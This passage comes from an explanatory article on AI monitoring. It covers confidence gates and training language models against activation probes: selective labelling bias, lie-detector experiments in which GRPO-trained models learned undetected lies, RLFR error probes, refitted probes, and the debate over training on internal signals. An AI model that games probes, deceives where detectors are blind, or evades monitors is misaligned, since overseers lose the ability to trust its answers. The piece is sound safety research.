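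Self-REF still made confident errors, particularly in technical subjects. In one example, the model chose the wrong number of clock cycles for a computing problem and attached the confident token, although the large model answered correctly. With full labels, a similar error would teach the model when to be unconfident, but if only the answers the gate sent for checking were labeled, it would never enter the training data.

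### Training on the gate's own labels

Neither Gatekeeper nor Self-REF tests what happens when the gate chooses which answers get labels and the model then trains on those labels. Their results show that a model can learn from complete labels when to escalate, but not that it could learn this from labels for only the answers it already holds back.

Training on labels for only the held-back answers will probably bias the model towards passing more answers. In the first batch above, the reviewer labels 200 held-back answers, 120 right and 80 wrong. If the developers apply Self-REF to these labels, the 120 right answers train the model to be more confident where its confidence was low. The 80 wrong answers confirm its low confidence. The 40 confident errors are never labelled, so they don't train it to be less confident. The labels can therefore move answers from below the threshold to above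 it, but can't directly move any the other way.

That is an inference, and training on some questions also changes a model's behaviour on others. Correcting errors the model was unsure about could make it doubt similar errors that now pass the gate, and the net effect might even be an improvement. Still, Cacioli's filter left a model reporting 95% confidence on everything, which shows how much one-sided selection can distort a confidence report. That filter removed the examples that warranted doubt, whereas the gate removes the errors that the model doesn't doubt.

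Such a loop could easily arise in a system like the one in *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026), where a small model sends court communications to units of a public legal office and low-confidence decisions go to a person. The paper notes that sending a document to one unit reveals only whether that unit was right, not which other unit would have been. The researchers trained the model mainly on synthetic documents with known labels, so they didn't test training on corrections collected through the gate.

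A direct test could train three copies of a model for several rounds. The first would get labels for every answer, the second only for held-back answers, and the third for held-back answers plus a 5% random audit, with weighting. The researchers would keep a complete set of labels for evaluation and compare error rates among passed answers when all three copies escalate at the same rate. If the second copy's passed answers got worse while its accuracy on labelled answers improved, the missing labels would be causing the damage predicted here.

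## What happens when the gate reads the model's activations?

Training with a probe in the gate can make a model more honest or accurate, but it can also teach the model to give bad answers that score well. In experiments so far, the outcome has depended mainly on how many bad answers the probe misses, how freely the model can search for them, and whether researchers refit the probe as the model changes.

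### Probes for error and probes for dishonesty

Some probes predict whether a claim is false, and others predict whether the model is being dishonest. Results for one kind may not hold for the other, because a model can be wrong without being dishonest. Suppose a bridge opened in 1937 but a model believes it opened in 1932. If the model answers "1932", it makes an honest mistake, which a perfect dishonesty probe wouldn't flag. If it answers "1937" to mislead the user, it is lying, but a perfect error probe wouldn't flag the answer because it is correct.

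In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict factual errors, using claims that a larger model had checked with web searches. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave studied deception, which they define narrowly as directly contradicting information in the conversation. The truth is always in the prompt, so a deceptive answer can't come from missing knowledge, though it could come from misreading it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) is also about dishonesty and compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to plain questions.

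A gate meant to catch ordinary mistakes needs an error probe. A dishonesty probe has the same limitation as OpenAI's confessions, which mostly missed failures the model didn't recognise. But the lie-detector experiments are still relevant to a gate that uses an error probe, because they show how a model responds when a probe's decisions shape its training.

### Why activations look harder to game than words

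A model can change its stated confidence without changing its answer by writing a different number after it. A probe looks harder to game because it reads activations that the model also uses to produce the answer, so changing them could make the answer worse. The probe also doesn't depend on the model to report anything.

This protection is limited, because a linear probe reads only one direction among thousands. Training can lower the probe's score by moving the activations along that direction. If the rest of the model barely uses that direction, the model's behaviour hardly changes.

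For example, suppose dishonest answers score 2 on average and honest ones −2, and the gate withholds anything above 0. If training lowers every score by 4, dishonest answers then average −2 and honest ones −6. The gate now passes nearly everything, although the probe ranks the answers as well as before. Lowering the threshold to −4 would make the gate work as it did before training, much as a new temperature can correct an overall shift in confidence.

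A model can also get better scores by changing only the text it writes. Every probe misclassifies some answers, and training that rewards good scores makes the ones that score too well more common, as we would expect from Goodhart's law.

### A frozen copy or the changing model

A fixed probe can read either a frozen copy of the original model or the model in training, and these designs put different pressures on the model. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the model in training writes answer $y$, and let $s_\theta(y)$ be the probe's score for that answer, with higher scores now meaning better answers. The average score is $J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,s_\theta(y)$, and its gradient has two parts:

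$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\sum_y s_\theta(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y)}_{\text{changes which answers the model writes}} + \underbrace{\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla s_\theta(y)}_{\text{changes the activations behind each answer}}.$$

When researchers use a frozen copy of the original model, they feed it each new answer and apply the probe to the copy's activations. The same text always gets the same score, so the second part of the gradient is zero. The model being trained can improve its score only by writing different text, but it can still learn to write answers that the probe scores incorrectly.

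If the probe stays fixed while the model trains, an answer's score can change even when its text doesn't. Training directly shapes the activations if the gradient passes through the probe. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the gradient doesn't pass through the probe because the algorithm treats the score as a plain number. The activations can still drift as the model learns, which leaves the probe out of date.

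A frozen copy also has drawbacks. Researchers have to store and run a second model, and its activations reflect how the original model represents the text, which may differ from how the trained model represents it. For example, if the trained model has learned a new fact, the frozen copy's activations might represent a correct statement of that fact as an error.

### A lie detector that decides which answers experts review

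In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the answers the lie detector flags go to expensive experts. Cheap labellers judge the rest and usually prefer a lie to the truth when they don't notice the lie.

The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app's log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

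Cundy and Gleave trained the detector on 5% of the examples, using the true labels. It was a fixed linear probe on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. For the other examples, they simulated the labellers' preferences with a formula. A truthful answer was worth 1, a caught lie −1 and an undetected lie 2, and the difference between two answers' values set the chance of preferring one to the other, as is commonly assumed in reward modelling. An undetected lie was therefore preferred to a truthful answer 73% of the time. For a caught lie, Cundy and Gleave report about 5%, but these values produce 12%.

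The reward for an undetected lie might seem harmless if the detector catches most lies. If it catches a share $d$ of them, a randomly chosen lie is worth

$$2(1-d) - d = 2-3d$$

on average. This is less than the truth's value of 1 whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. But a model doesn't have to choose its lies at random. If it can learn which lies the detector misses, each of those is worth 2, however sensitive the detector is overall.

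The researchers compared two training algorithms. With group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the language model wrote its own answers, and a reward model trained on the labels scored them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains on fixed pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The model doesn't write new answers during DPO, so it can't learn by trial and error which lies earn a reward.

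| Algorithm | Lies the detector caught | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the lying rate jumped to more than 85% once the detector caught fewer than about three quarters of lies. At that sensitivity, a random lie would still have earned much less reward than the truth, so the model must have learned to favour lies that the detector missed. The detector used in training rarely caught the resulting models lying.

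With DPO, the lying rate rose gradually as the detector became less sensitive, and stayed below 25% at realistic sensitivities. At a sensitivity of 82%, the formula would have ranked the lie higher in about 17% to 23% of pairs, depending on which figure for caught lies is right. The DPO model lied at about that rate, which suggests that it learned how often the labels favoured lies but not how to exploit the detector. However, algorithms that train on a model's own answers usually give better results in other respects, so choosing DPO can make the model worse in those respects.

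The strength of the KL penalty also mattered when the detector missed many lies. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, models trained with a penalty strength below 0.05 gave undetected deceptive answers about 90% of the time, and deception fell towards zero as the penalty grew stronger. The strength mattered much less when the detector caught 91% of lies, and it made no significant difference with DPO. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) likewise reports that strong enough KL and detector penalties can produce honest models in a programming task.

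Such a penalty can only preserve honesty that the reference model already has. Here the starting model had been trained to be honest, though the researchers then fine-tuned it on the preferred answers, some of which were lies. They also doubt that a strong penalty would be practical for leading models, since current methods for training reasoning models use weaker ones.

The detector's threshold may be the easiest thing to change. In the KL experiments, allowing 10 false alarms per 1,000 truthful answers instead of 1 raised the share of lies caught from about 68% to 91%. Each false alarm wastes a review, so an operator who wants only to save experts' time could choose a threshold that misses more lies. The model can learn from those missed lies and become much less honest.

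Even after the detector failed at its original threshold, many of the deceptive GRPO model's answers still scored higher for deception than truthful answers did. A lower threshold would therefore have caught more lies but also raised more false alarms. An operator watching only the share of flagged answers would have seen it fall and taken that as a sign of growing honesty.

More capable reward models may increase deception. When Cundy and Gleave trained one directly on the true reward values, GRPO generally led to more deception at the same detector sensitivity. A better reward model can learn more precisely which lies go undetected. Language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

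The labellers followed a fixed formula. The experiment used only one dataset and did not measure how useful the honest answers were. GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive and agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so small differences in the lying rates may not be meaningful. The rise under GRPO is much too large to be explained by the judge's errors.

### Rewarding corrections with frozen probes

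Prasad and colleagues used error probes to train a model to correct its own false claims. Their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), finds likely errors, then rewards the model for dealing with them. They trained Gemma 3 12B on questions that need long factual answers in fields such as biology, law and history.

One probe marks each checkable claim as the model writes, and another estimates the chance that the claim is false. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system acts as a confidence gate by prompting the model itself to keep, retract or correct the claim.

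During training, two further probes score the retractions and corrections. They read a frozen copy of the original model. The reward for an attempt is

$$\text{probe score}\times\text{readability}\times\text{relevance},$$

where the original model judges readability and relevance. A low value for either reduces the whole reward, so a model can't earn much by writing broken or irrelevant text that happens to please the probe. Training also encouraged a mix of 60% corrections and 40% retractions, because retracting a claim is easier than supplying the right fact.

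The full system reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original model. At test time, the monitoring probes kept running, and the reward probes helped choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims without help | 10 |
| Earlier corrections in the text made the model's later claims more accurate | 35 |
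| Corrections and retractions resolved false claims | 13 |

For every 100 false claims the original model made, the full system left 42, but the trained model alone still made 90, so most of the benefit depended on running the probes after training. Some of the benefit didn't require training. An untrained model with the same monitoring and its own corrections placed in the text reduced false claims by about as much as the trained model did when its corrections stayed outside the text (31%).

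Prasad and colleagues checked whether the trained model hallucinated less because it made fewer claims. Without corrections in the text, it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. With corrections in the text, it made 59.1, about 7% fewer, which could explain only a small part of the 58% reduction. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's 50.9% of the time.

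The reward probes also still worked. They selected successful corrections and retractions about equally often whether the researchers applied them to the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's, though this comparison used only one training run. The monitoring probes worked too, but training hadn't put direct pressure on them. With corrections in the text, 85% of the claims they flagged were false, but they caught only 56% of all false claims. The system corrected 22% of the caught claims, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

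Choosing among corrections by probe score worked better than relying on the model's own written judgement. When Gemma rated 256 of its attempts from 1 to 10, its choices succeeded almost 15 percentage points less often than the probes' choices. The activations contained useful information missing from the ratings, which fits the weak link between stated and internal confidence in other models.

The probes were also cheaper, costing about 3,800 dollars to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated 344,000 dollars for Gemini with web search. Prasad and colleagues suggest using an expensive checker only when a probe is unsure. That would create another confidence gate, with the usual risk that nobody checks the probe's confident mistakes.

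The RLFR researchers credit the frozen copy and the limits on the text with preventing the model from gaming the probes. The frozen copy can't be the whole explanation, because Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations, and GRPO still produced undetected deception. The difference in incentives may be more important. In the lie-detector experiment, an undetected lie received a higher reward than the truth. In RLFR, a false correction that misled the probe could receive as much reward as a true one but had no built-in advantage, so learning to make good corrections may have been the easier way to raise the reward.

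Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training could change this result. They used the same grading system to label the probes' training data and evaluate the final model, so a mistake in Gemini's fact-checking could affect both. They audited labels by hand to reduce this risk. In rare cases, repeated corrections made the model's text break down.

### Refitting the probe as the model changes

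If a probe reads the changing model, researchers can refit it after every training step. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares this with keeping the probe fixed. The model writes answers, and training adjusts its parameters to lower the probes' scores for the undesired behaviour. For $K$ probes and $|\mathcal{T}|$ tokens, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\bigl(0,\,1+z_k(h_t)\bigr) + \beta L_{\text{KL}},$$

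where $z_k(h_t)$ is probe $k$'s score for token $t$. A score of 2 adds 3 to the sum for that token, while a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. The gradient passes through the probe, so this method puts much more direct pressure on the activations than RLFR does. The KL term keeps the model close to the original on ordinary requests.

After each update, the researchers run the same labelled examples through the current model and continue training the probes on the new activations. The probes can then follow changes in how the model represents the behaviour.

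The comparison with fixed probes covers only harmfulness. It uses two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that readily complied with harmful requests, one because the researchers had removed its refusals. The table gives each model's average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, across 40 direct requests.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Modified Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One linear probe, fixed | 0.61 | 0.53 |
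| One linear probe, refitted after each update | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 16 non-linear probes, fixed | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 non-linear probes, refitted after each update | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With a fixed probe, the training loss fell to zero while the models remained harmful. Refitting the probe made a far larger difference than using a more complex one. Training a completely new probe after each update also worked, with harmfulness between 0.05 and 0.22, so the most important factor was updating the probe as the model changed.

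A low harmfulness score didn't mean the answers were good. The models almost never refused openly, and many of their answers, especially Mistral's, were broken text. A probe penalises signs of harm but doesn't show the model what a useful alternative would be. Similarly, a useless answer can pass a gate because it contains nothing objectionable.

The honesty results are more encouraging. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, with refitted dishonesty probes and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model wrote one with invented evidence, while a trained version objected that the premise was false.

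| Refitted probes | Honesty on MASK | AUROC of a fresh probe, similar data | AUROC of a fresh probe, MASK data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| One linear probe | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 16 non-linear probes | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Several linear probes | 0.75 | – | – |

The answers stayed coherent, and the models kept at least 95% of their general ability. But for each kind of probe, the researchers picked the most honest version from up to 30 training steps, using the same 100 prompts on which they report honesty. This favours versions that happened to do well on those prompts, so the real gains are probably somewhat smaller. Each score also has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

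The study didn't test fixed honesty probes, so it doesn't show that refitting was necessary for the gain in honesty. The harmfulness results make that plausible, but honesty could respond differently.

After the model was trained, fresh probes detected dishonesty almost perfectly on test data that resembled the probes' own training data. They did much worse on MASK data, with an AUROC of about 0.7, but so did probes on the original model. Training the model therefore did little damage to detection, but a fresh probe would still be a weak gate under the kind of pressure MASK applies. An operator would need labelled examples from the gate's own task to know which result applies.

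After models were trained with fixed probes, fresh probes for harmfulness worked about as well as they did on the original models. Harmful and harmless text could still be distinguished in the activations, but the old probe no longer put the boundary in the right place. A fixed probe can therefore fail completely as a training signal while the behaviour remains detectable, and a successful fresh probe doesn't prove that training improved the behaviour.

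### Preference training and direct penalties

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used a probe to train a model without passing the gradient through the probe. Gemma 3 1B wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments, and the probe scored the replies before training began. DPO then trained the model to prefer the reply scored least toxic for each comment over the one scored most toxic.

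For comparison, the researchers used a separate classifier that read only the text. They then trained new probes on each finished model to see whether its activations still revealed toxicity.

| Source of the preference labels | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.992 |

The original model gave toxic replies 23% of the time. All three methods reduced this, and the text classifier reduced it most. That is unsurprising because toxicity is visible in the text, and the same classifier measured the final result. A probe is more useful when the text doesn't reveal the problem, as with many lies.

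Using probes to choose the preferred replies left toxicity easier to detect. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training rewards the model for keeping the features that separate preferred from rejected replies. The lack of a gradient through the probe could explain why the model didn't learn to avoid the probe, but not why new probes worked worse after training with the classifier, which used no probe.

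They also added a direct penalty to supervised fine-tuning. While the model trained on toxic comments, it minimised

$$L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{toxic}}(h),$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the text, $p_{\text{toxic}}(h)$ is the fixed probe's estimate from the changing model's activations, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Fine-tuning without the penalty raised toxicity from 22% to 38%, and the penalty held it to 35%. The AUROC of the probe used in training was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty, while new probes reached 0.973. The old probe had lost a little accuracy, but toxicity remained easy to detect.

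Each condition had only one training run and a toxicity test of 100 prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies. The results support the view that fixed preference pairs put less pressure on a probe than a direct penalty does, as DPO did in the lie-detector experiment, but are too noisy to establish it.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

Some researchers argue that developers should never train on such signals, even if early results look good. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made this case in March 2025, calling the practice "the most forbidden technique". He distinguishes a model's output, X, from the method, M, that produced it and the technique, T, that people use to analyse M. His rule is "You train on [X]. Only [X]. Never [M], never [T]."

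Mowshowitz's reason is that people need T to discover when a model is misbehaving. If training rewards the model for satisfying T, he argues, the model learns to hide its thinking, and people lose the tool when they need it most. For a confidence gate, his argument would mean keeping the probe out of training so that it can independently check the finished model.

Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with this warning for language models, unless the analysis becomes reliable enough to catch every harmful thought. But he defends research on systems that hold beliefs and desires in separate parts. A detector would read the beliefs while the reward changed only the desires, so training wouldn't directly alter what the detector reads. Byrnes later added that the reward could still reinforce a deceptive plan that the detector missed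 by chance. The frozen copies in these experiments don't prevent that either.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended the research in February 2026 after criticism of Goodfire, the company behind RLFR. Goodfire wants to use interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each training example. Nanda argues that all training uses imperfect measures of what developers want, so experiments should determine whether internal signals are worse measures than outputs. He doesn't claim that leading AI companies should adopt such methods now.

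Nanda also doubts that the loss would be as complete as Mowshowitz fears, because interpretability includes many tools and training against one probe may leave others usable. He thinks it is an open question whether current tools are good enough to serve as an independent test at all, and says he doesn't yet trust any lie detector. He thinks internal signals could help with goals that are hard to specify from outputs, such as checking whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

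The disagreement is partly about who has to provide evidence. Nanda thinks forbidding the research would leave its risks and benefits unknown. A critic who replied to him worried that companies would adopt a useful technique unless someone had already shown that it hides misbehaviour. On this view, a lack of evidence of harm is a poor reason to proceed, because the training may weaken the tools that would reveal the harm.

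The experiments give each side some support. GRPO with an insensitive lie detector produced models that lied while the detector flagged few problems, which is the outcome Mowshowitz warns about. But the probes still worked after RLFR, and fresh probes could still detect dishonesty after training with refitted ones. As a compromise, Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping additional monitors out of training and using them to check whether the model has adapted to the ones used in training.

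Nanda worries more about repeatedly refitted probes than about fixed ones, because refitting keeps pushing the model to represent the behaviour in a way that no simple probe can read. The September 2026 results don't show this happening, but they cover at most 50 training steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. A longer run that tested for dishonesty with both expert labels and fresh probes would show whether the model was still becoming more honest or only harder to read.
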